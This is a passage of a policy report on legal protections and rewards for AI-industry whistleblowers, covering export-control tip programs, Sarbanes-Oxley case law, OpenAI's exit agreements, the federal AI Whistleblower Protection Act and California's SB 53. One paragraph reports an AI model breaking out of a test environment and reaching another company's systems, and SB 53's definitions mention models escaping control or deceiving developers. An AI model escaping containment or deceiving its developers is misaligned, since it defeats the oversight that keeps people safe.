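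The case attracted new attention in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair and reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed. US intelligence reportedly considers her a Chinese spy. The Chinese government calls the espionage claims unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Even if true, the claims would not show that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

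Officials became suspicious of Megaspeed without a new reward program and opened an investigation about two years before the affair became public. By December 2026 the investigation had lasted at least 23 months, long enough for four consecutive training runs like the one in the engineer's case. If Megaspeed did divert chips, an earlier warning might have helped, but a faster investigation could have helped more.

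Officials may suspect a company but still lack proof of where its chips went, especially when the warehouses and records are abroad and American investigators depend on local cooperation. A technician with serial numbers and delivery records could supply that proof. The bill would let her claim an award even if the investigation was already open, as long as the Secretary did not already have her information. But the Senate version would pay awards only for fines under the export-control statute. If the Justice Department ended the case with only a money-laundering penalty, she would have to apply to the Treasury instead. The House version would let the Secretary choose to pay awards for related cases brought by other agencies.

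Location tracking might provide some of the same proof. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its chips for government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called mandatory tracking untested and possibly infeasible. If tracking works, officials will depend less on insiders to locate chips, but they may still need someone to report customers who tamper with the software.

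### Capacity and cost

The sponsors argue that whistleblowers can expose smuggling networks that current enforcement misses, at no extra cost to taxpayers. Warner's office emphasises that the bill appropriates no new money. That makes the bill easier to pass, but the fund would stay empty until a whistleblower's case produced a fine. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to pay for the portal and the first investigations from its existing budget.

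Fairly small fines could pay for reviewing the tips. Suppose the bureau receives 1,000 tips a year and spends 20 hours reviewing each. It would need about 11 full-time reviewers, who might cost $2.2 million a year. If awards took the maximum 30% of fines, the bureau could cover that cost by collecting just over $3 million a year. Full investigations would cost far more, and most fines would come in years after the tips.

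Under the Senate's version, money left in the fund at the end of each fiscal year would go to the general Treasury, except what the department sets aside for outstanding awards. If a $300 million fine arrived in September, the bureau could not save part of it to pay investigators in October, when the new fiscal year begins. The House version would let the fund keep at least $100 million, which is a much better way to pay for investigations that take several years. Without such a reserve or a separate appropriation, the bureau could receive more credible tips than it can pursue, and investigations like the one into Megaspeed could become slower.

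Industry has objected mainly to the three measures attached to the defence bill. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a writer recalls voting in Congress in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He argues that new chip restrictions would similarly add cost and uncertainty and push customers toward Chinese suppliers.

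This objection applies less to a reward program, which requires no new licences or hardware. Companies would face more investigations, some of them groundless, and might spend more checking their customers. The House version's findings list stronger internal compliance as a benefit. Foreign customers might still dislike the US government paying their employees to report on them, but those that obey the rules have much less reason to worry.

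The growth of Chinese chipmaking more seriously limits how much the program could help enforce a cap or a ban. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These chips may be slower than the ones in the example, but there were more than five times as many as the example run uses. A project that can buy enough of them does not need smugglers, so paying people to report smuggling would not reveal it.

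## How anti-retaliation law works and how well it protects

An employer can fire a whistleblower years before she receives any reward. In the earlier inequality, good protection against retaliation lowers both r, the chance that the engineer's employer punishes her, and L, how much she loses if it does.

The United States protects whistleblowers at private companies through many separate statutes, each for one subject, such as aviation safety, food or pipelines, rather than through one general law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers fraud at listed companies. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same test of retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), so court rulings on Sarbanes-Oxley matter well beyond finance.

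### What an employee has to show

A retaliation claim requires a protected disclosure. Under the statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, an employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or a federal law on shareholder fraud. Her belief can be mistaken, as long as it is reasonable. She must report to a federal agency, Congress, or a supervisor or someone else at the company with the authority to investigate.

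The engineer's report might not qualify if it gives only the model's FLOP total, because exceeding a compute cap is not in itself fraud. If her employer is a listed company that has told investors it obeys the cap, reporting that deception too would strengthen her claim to protection. The Act usually would not protect her if she worked for a private developer. However, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors, which could include a technician who maintains the cluster.

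California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of any state or federal law. If Congress enacted a compute cap, an engineer employed in California who reported a breach would be protected from the first day, even if the cap had no whistleblower provision. Today the law would not protect her for reporting a secret training run of the same size, because the run would break no rule. New York's law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has occurred.

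She must then show that the employer knew about her report. This is harder if she reported anonymously, because the company can say it didn't know who the whistleblower was. Under Labor Department rules, she can instead show that the employer suspected her, so evidence that managers had searched for the source and settled on her would help.

Retaliation can be dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment or other unfavourable treatment at work. Some effective forms of retaliation at an AI developer would be harder to prove. A manager could move an engineer to a dull project or remove her access to the training cluster, and call either change routine reorganisation.

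### The contributing-factor test and Murray v. UBS

Most disputes are about why the employer acted. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second conversation. The bank said it did so as part of job cuts that affected thousands of employees after a $2.3 billion loss at a London trading desk, as Stempel and Luthi report in *UBS règle un litige de longue date avec un dénonciateur à New York*.

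Sarbanes-Oxley handles such conflicting accounts in two steps. The employee must first show that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning that it played some part, even if it was not the main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report.

The second standard is much stricter than the first. Suppose a jury finds that the engineer's report played some part in her dismissal, but also thinks it 60% likely that her company would have laid her off anyway. Courts don't put numbers on these standards, but 60% would satisfy an ordinary "more likely than not" test but probably fall short of clear and convincing evidence, so the engineer would probably win.

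UBS argued that Murray also had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility towards him for speaking up. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in February 2024. It held that an employer discriminates when it treats an employee worse because of his report, whether or not it is hostile towards him (Justia, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2024). This helps employees considerably, because managers rarely put such hostility in writing.

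Murray still lost his verdict a year later. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three appeals judges in New York ruled that this definition was too broad. They reasoned that if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, the whistleblowing has "affected" the process even if it played no part in the decision. Murray had cited other appeals courts that used the broader definition, but the judges answered that none of those cases had considered whether it was suitable for a jury. One of the cases came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, so an AI company's employee may find it easier to prove retaliation there than in New York. Murray then asked the Supreme Court to review the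 ruling, claiming in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight appeals courts had adopted the broader definition.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal in November 2025. The trial judge ordered a new trial in February 2026, and the two sides settled in principle the next month (Jarvis, 2026, *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order*). This was 14 years after his dismissal. He had lost a verdict of $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 in other damages, plus about $1.77 million in legal fees and costs, according to Miller Nash. The legal bill was almost twice the compensation, so a whistleblower who had to pay it herself would have lost money despite winning. Rules that make a losing employer pay are therefore essential.

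### How the choice of recipient can cost a whistleblower protection

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns and develops data centres. He told senior management that he suspected violations of securities law, and says the company dismissed him shortly afterwards. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers whistleblowers better terms than Sarbanes-Oxley (*Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, 2018, Chan Robles).

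| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The SEC |
| Where the claim begins | The Labor Department | Federal court |
| Usual time limit | 180 days | Six years |
| Back pay | Actual amount, with interest | Double, with interest |

All nine justices ruled against Somers in February 2018. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and he had told only his managers. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but he had missed its 180-day deadline. He had no claim under either Act, so the courts never had to decide whether his suspicions were right or why the company dismissed him.

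An employee who reports to both her manager and the SEC keeps the Dodd-Frank protection, even if her employer punishes her for the internal report. It is therefore safest to contact the SEC before telling anyone else, or at the same time. Few engineers would guess this, and many would start with a manager they trust.

A law that enforces a compute cap could have the same flaw if it protected only reports to the new licensing authority. An engineer who called the FBI or asked the company's lawyers whether a licence existed might then lose her protection. Protecting reports to managers, Congress and every federal agency would cost the government very little.

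### How claims fare in practice

OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, investigates complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and 24 other laws. It recorded 803 outcomes in Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest years for which it has published figures.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Taken to federal court before OSHA decided | 89 | 11% |
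| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |
| Upheld by OSHA | 9 | 1% |

OSHA found in the employee's favour nine times in six years. About one complaint in five ended in either a settlement or a finding for the employee. The rate across all the laws OSHA enforces was slightly higher, at one in four.

These figures are a poor guide to how often employers get away with retaliation. OSHA dismisses many complaints because the employee missed a deadline or worked for a company the law didn't cover, and some employees complain about firings that had nothing to do with a report. A strong claim may have a much better chance than one in five. But the settlements include an unknown number of small sums that people accepted because they needed money.

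The odds limit how much the engineer can rely on compensation. Suppose she has a 20% chance of winning or settling, and would then recover her entire $2 million loss. Her expected loss from being punished falls only from $2 million to $1.6 million. With the other values used earlier, the smallest penalty that makes reporting worthwhile drops from $50 million to $40 million, a much smaller drop than if the punishment were prevented altogether.

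Investigations are also slow. The Department of Labor OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, sampled 75 investigations from OSHA's western region, which includes California. Of these, 66 had overrun the legal limit of 30, 60 or 90 days, by an average of 634 days, and 72 lacked at least one essential element. The auditors found no misconduct and attributed the problems partly to heavy caseloads. Nationally, investigations took 279 days on average, according to a 2020 audit that the National Employment Law Project cites.

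Caseloads have since grown from about 22 new cases per employee in 2023 to about 29 in 2025, as the program's staff fell from 145 to 114 and new cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the department's 2027 budget plan would move 38 of these staff to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would handle all complaints except those about workplace safety. That office would receive about a third of the staff and about 30% of the cases, so the move by itself would not relieve the shortage.

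Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who has waited 180 days without a final decision from the department can take her claim to federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to pay a lawyer or find one willing to work for a share of any money she wins, and Murray's case shows how long a determined employer can keep a lawsuit going.

### What happens to whistleblowers, and whether protection changes behaviour

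Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the named employees who exposed corporate fraud in their sample (about 14 of 17) reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. This happened even though their accusations had largely held up. The sample leaves out anonymous whistleblowers, who had a better chance of avoiding punishment, and people whose employers quietly fixed the problem. It also leaves out everyone who stayed silent because they expected the same treatment.

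*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested whether people report more when dismissal would hurt them less. American states set their own unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly without making workplaces more dangerous. The paper compared safety complaints to OSHA from workplaces in states where benefits rose with complaints from workplaces elsewhere, and found that complaints increased when benefits did.

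This is useful evidence for the L in the inequality because the payment was unrelated to whistleblowing, so it could not have attracted people hoping for a reward. States might have raised benefits when their economies were changing in other ways, but comparing many states over many years reduces that risk. The amounts are tiny by the standards of AI companies. At California's long-standing maximum of $450 a week for 26 weeks, the engineer would receive $11,700. The finding probably applies better to data-centre technicians than to senior researchers, unless a special fund replaced much more of a researcher's pay.

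Protection may also affect how companies behave. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, used retaliation complaints that employees filed with OSHA under Sarbanes-Oxley to identify companies facing a whistleblower's allegation. After the allegation, accounting irregularities and aggressive tax avoidance fell relative to similar companies without one, and the effect lasted at least two years.

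A company's conduct might have improved anyway, since an allegation often comes when misconduct is at its worst. The comparison companies only partly solve this problem, because they may not have been behaving as badly beforehand. If the effect is real, a retaliation complaint has some value even when OSHA dismisses it, because it alerts boards, auditors and regulators. But better behaviour over the following two years would come too late to stop a single prohibited training run.

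### Contracts that keep employees quiet

A developer can also discourage reports before anyone makes one. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal company information. Developers have legitimate reasons for them, since competitors would pay well for training methods. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even when it relies only on public facts. Companies usually ask departing employees to sign these in exchange for money.

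Several federal rules override such contracts. An employee cannot waive her rights under Sarbanes-Oxley, and an employer cannot force her to arbitrate a claim under the Act. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids any action to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone.

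The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. That sum would be a minor expense for a large AI developer. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from approaching the SEC voluntarily. The rule covers only communication with the SEC, so a contract could still try to stop the engineer from telling a compute regulator about the run.

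The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 fills part of this gap. It gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under a compute cap, the engineer could therefore give training logs to the licensing authority without being liable for stealing trade secrets.

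The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or foreign regulators. It also requires a suspected violation, so it would not cover someone who disclosed a dangerous but lawful training run today. The statute doesn't mention claims for breach of contract or for breaking into computer systems to obtain the evidence. A company can also still sue. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge let a trade-secret claim proceed against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because the record did not yet show that the immunity applied. The engineer would be wise to see a lawyer before copying anything, and to take only what she needs to prove the violation.

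### The OpenAI disputes

The best-known test of these rules in the AI industry came in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned that spring after losing confidence that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to mention the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested.

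Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That is about the same as the smaller of the two losses assumed for the engineer. Most of his colleagues signed, but he risked the money for the freedom to speak, with no reward on offer, so he must have valued that freedom very highly.

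The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

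In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking about risks, and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their most contested request was that companies not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would decide too early that the channels had failed, or publish details that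 helped its rivals.

In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the contracts required staff to give up whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. If the allegations were true, the contracts closely resembled the ones that had cost Monolith $225,000. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It later published its policy on raising concerns.

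Press coverage led OpenAI to change the contracts within days, and the law played little part. The coverage worked because OpenAI needed to keep recruiting researchers who read the news. A developer running a secret project would care less about its reputation with recruits, and its staff would be less likely to show a reporter their contracts.

Disputes about dismissals have been harder to settle. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking. He says the document was harmless and that he had shared it with outside researchers for feedback. He also says the company had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

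In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that in the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies this, and no court has tested either account.

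Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger protections, argue that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation. Under the contributing-factor test, this might be easier to prove than they suggest. The short interval between her objections and her dismissal would be evidence that the objections contributed to it, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An honest and thorough investigation of the discrimination complaint could provide that evidence. Finding a law that applies would be harder. Objecting to a lawful product does not count as reporting shareholder fraud, and under California's general law she would have to show that she reasonably believed the launch would break a rule. Bills in Congress would extend protection to warnings about serious dangers that break no law.

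### What a successful claim cannot restore

The usual remedies are reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other harm. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki* also lists damages for emotional distress and lost reputation, and "front pay", which covers future earnings when the employee cannot reasonably return to the job. Not every statute offers all of these remedies.

For AI employees, much of the loss is in shares, and the amount depends on when a court values them. Suppose the engineer loses $2 million in unvested shares, which would have vested in equal parts at the end of each of the next four years, and the share price rises by 50% a year. Her loss is $2 million if the court uses the price on the day of her dismissal, about $6.1 million if it values each part on the day it would have vested, and about $15.2 million if it assumes she would have kept all the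 shares until a judgment five years after her dismissal.

Sarbanes-Oxley entitles an employee who wins her case to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", so she could argue for the highest valuation of her shares. Her employer would answer that she might have sold early or left for a competitor, and a court might consider the growth too speculative to count. If the share price had fallen, the employer would ask for the later valuation. A legislature could avoid this dispute by requiring the company to deliver the shares themselves, with the same rights as before.

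Reinstatement is also worth less in a fast-moving field. After two years away, the engineer could return to the same title and find her colleagues working on systems she had never seen. They may also avoid her. OSHA can order her employer to take her back sooner, while an appeal continues, but only after finding in her favour. OSHA found in favour of whistleblowers nine times in six years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

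Leaving the company might be no easier. Only a handful of developers train the largest models, and their senior staff know each other. Labor Department rules under Sarbanes-Oxley also protect job applicants, but a rejected applicant seldom learns the reason and would struggle to prove retaliation. An engineer on an H-1B work visa normally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country, so she may have to move abroad years before she receives any back pay.

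## Whistleblower provisions for AI companies in United States bills and state laws

Most of the statutes described so far would not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful training run. Several bills and state laws now address AI workers directly. They differ in whom they protect, what those people may report, who must receive the report, and what a whistleblower can recover if her employer punishes her. Of these, only the chip-smuggling bill would pay a reward.

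### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with five other senators, three of them Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it would apply to a private start-up. It would also protect a technician at a cloud company who reports a customer's violation.

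A whistleblower could report two kinds of problem. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An employee who warns that her company keeps its best model on a poorly protected server would qualify, even if nobody has stolen anything yet.

The second is an "AI violation", which is either any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. In both cases, a reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.

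Sayidali and colleagues consider the danger standard the bill's most important feature, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. They cite the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government agency would have had no clear protection.

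The bill might not fully protect that employee either, because the violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger, not the danger alone. If she went to the agency before her managers knew of the risk, the company could argue that it had no chance to respond. If they knew and had added some safeguards, the dispute would be over whether those safeguards were appropriate. She would need only a reasonable belief that they were not, but a cautious employee might still hesitate. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

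The standard also has to exclude ordinary disagreements about strategy. An employee who thinks her company is building AI too quickly has a serious concern, but it isn't specific. Companies have a fair interest in being able to overrule staff on such questions, which would be difficult if the law protected every objection.

### Who must receive the report, and what a whistleblower could recover

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and members or committees of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate. An employee who told only her manager would therefore be protected, unlike Paul Somers under the Dodd-Frank Act. The bill would not protect reports to journalists or outside safety researchers.

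An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the whistleblower, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including lawyers' fees. She would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The agency that would handle her complaint has a backlog and already takes far longer than the law allows.

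Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the federal bill's time limit as six years, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. The initial complaint must follow the procedures of an aviation-safety law, which gives employees only 90 days to file. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedures but sets its own limit of 180 days, which this bill does not do. An engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose her right to complain and, with it, her right to sue. A sentence in the bill setting a longer deadline for complaints would solve this.

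Because the bill offers no reward, only conscience could outweigh the engineer's expected loss of $1 million from reporting. Suppose the bill gave her a 20% chance of winning if her employer punished her, and a court treated her whole $2 million loss as back pay and doubled it. Her expected recovery if punished would be $800,000, which would reduce her expected loss from reporting to $600,000. If the court refused to double the value of lost shares, which make up much of an AI researcher's pay, her expected loss would be closer to $800,000. The bill would help more if it deterred employers from retaliating.

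### Contracts that waive these rights

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive the bill's rights or remedies, and the ban would include agreements that force an employee into private arbitration before she can complain. The bill would also cover retaliation after she leaves, so a company that cancelled a former employee's shares because she had spoken to Congress would probably break the law.

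The bill would not have settled the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which mainly restricted public criticism. It protects what people tell officials and managers, so a departing employee could still lose money for refusing to promise silence in public. It also makes a waiver unenforceable but does not fine the company that wrote it, and an employee who doesn't know the clause is void may obey it anyway. The SEC's rule is stronger here because it lets the agency fine the company.

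### The engineer's case under the bill

If the bill became law but Congress set no compute cap, the engineer's protection would depend on what she knew besides the size of the run. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP breaks no federal law and isn't a specific danger. If she knew her managers had ignored test results in which the model gave real help with making a biological weapon, she could report that. She could also report weak security if the model was as capable as the best in the industry.

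If Congress capped AI training, unlicensed training above the cap would be a breach of federal law committed while developing AI. That breach alone would be enough for the bill to protect an employee who reported it to a regulator, Congress or her manager. A state cap would not have the same effect, because the bill's definition covers federal law but not state law.

### The bill's progress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, the same day, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Later in 2025, a coalition of 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection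 Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding protection for contractors and meaningful remedies, but Grassley's original bill already had both. In early December it was still unclear whether the final defence bill would include the amendment.

Grassley also tried to speed up his own bill in late September 2026 by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate unless a senator objects, Legal 500 reports. The bill was still pending on November 5, and no report of its passage had appeared by early December. Like the chip-smuggling bill, it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January. Its support from both parties should help. It should also help that the bill limits only what employers may do to their staff,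 so legislators can vote for it without taking a position on a compute cap.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a whistleblower law written for AI companies, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that secretly began a training run of that size would be covered as soon as the run started.

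The special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A member of a safety-testing team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training code probably would not, and neither would a purchasing manager, a data-centre technician or an outside contractor.

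SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that the company has broken the law's rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is much higher than the federal bill's. A safety tester who expected a model to help criminals kill ten people might have no protection under SB 53 unless she could also report a violation of the law's rules.

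Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. The law forbids developers from adopting a policy or signing a contract that prevents such reports, whereas the federal bill would only make such a contract unenforceable.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the whistleblower every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This could work well when a middle manager has hidden a bad test result. It would do little about a run that the company's leaders had approved, because other executives who knew of the run would still see the report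 and could warn their colleagues. A quarterly briefing could also come too late to stop a training run that breaks the limit for only 116 days.

The state's maximum fine of $1 million per violation applies to breaches of the law's safety and disclosure duties, such as failing to report an incident or ignoring a published safety plan. It does not cover retaliation, and the whistleblower gets no share of it. An employee who suffers retaliation has to sue, but can ask the court to order a stop to the retaliation while the case continues, and can recover legal fees if she wins.

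### The criticism that late amendments narrowed SB 53

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An earlier draft had covered some contractors and unpaid advisers.

The narrow definition is a serious weakness when a training run is secret. Suppose 200 people understand the run and ten of them work on safety. By the earlier formula, those ten would each need a yearly reporting rate of about 14% for a 50% chance that at least one reports within six months, compared with 0.7% if all 200 could report safely. A developer that planned to break the law could also keep its safety staff out of the project, so that nobody who knew about the run would have SB 53's special protection.

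California's general whistleblower law protects many of the people whom SB 53 leaves out, which partly answers this criticism.

### California's general law as a fallback

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in any job who report a violation of state law, including SB 53. A training engineer who reports that her company is ignoring its published safety plan can therefore rely on section 1102.5, although SB 53's own whistleblower section doesn't cover her.

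The earlier conclusion about the general law therefore needs qualifying. A secret run of 5×10^26 FLOP breaks no rule by its size alone, but a large developer must publish a safety plan for its most powerful models and follow it. If the company promises in its plan to test for dangerous abilities at a certain stage of training, then skips the test to keep the run secret, the engineer has a violation to report. To recognize it, she would need to compare the plan with what she has seen. A smaller developer has no such duty, so its employees would be less likely to find a violation.

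If a federal cap were in place, California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who refused to work on a training run that exceeded it, as well as one who reported the run. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the violation, so a complaint to the manager who had approved the run would still count.

The remedies are reasonably strong. A court can award lost pay, other damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer offers another explanation. Because 90 days covers most of the 116-day period in the example, a company that fired her during the run would often face this presumption.

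Two groups still have little protection. The first is self-employed contractors, because they are not employees, although under California's strict test some people whom a company calls contractors are legally employees. The second is employees outside the safety teams who see a danger but no broken rule. SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from safety staff, and the general law, which covers all staff, protects only reports of violations.

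### New York, Illinois and other states

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, regulates large AI developers much as SB 53 does but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law, section 740 of the Labor Law. Section 740 is broader than California's law. It covers current and former employees and many individual contractors, and it protects reports of a suspected violation or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York would therefore be protected today if she reported a dangerous training run that broke no rule, though she would need evidence of the danger beyond the run's FLOP total.

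She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to the authorities. In the engineer's case that would be a serious mistake, because the company could move the work or delete the logs. The law makes an exception if she reasonably expects her employer to destroy evidence or conceal the activity. This should cover a run that managers are already hiding, but she would have to know about the exception. She has two years to sue for retaliation. If she wins, she can recover her job or future earnings, back pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

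Illinois regulates the same kind of developer through SB 315. Employees there can use the state's general Whistleblower Act in addition to any protections in SB 315. Since January 2025, the Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as illegal conduct, although Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct and name New York as the exception. An employee who reports in good faith to a supervisor or a public agency could recover her job, back pay and up to $10,000 in additional damages.

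Other states may follow. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a January bill, combined safety plans for developers with whistleblower protections for people who work on the most powerful models. In Texas, which has several very large data centres, the main whistleblower statute covers only public employees. Private employees can sue if they are fired for refusing to commit a crime, but they have no general protection for reporting one. A technician in Texas could therefore have very different rights from an engineer in San Francisco who reports the same training run, and this is a strong argument for a federal law.

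### New York's call for tips

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General asked AI workers to submit tips through an online portal. This gives insiders an obvious place to report and shows them that somebody wants their information, which matters because many whistleblowers fear that nobody will act. But the request can't create new legal rights. Section 740 would protect workers in New York, while those elsewhere would depend on their own state's law.

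SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General and to federal authorities, so a safety tester in San Francisco who contacted New York authorities could lose its protection. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency, which should include New York's, but only if she was reporting a violation. If her concern was a danger that broke no rule, she would be safer reporting it to California's Attorney General.

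The portal also doesn't give New York authority over training runs. The state has no compute cap, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force when the Attorney General asked for tips. In the meantime, the office could use its general powers against fraud, for example against a company that had lied to customers about its safety practices.

### Federal bills that could add or remove protection

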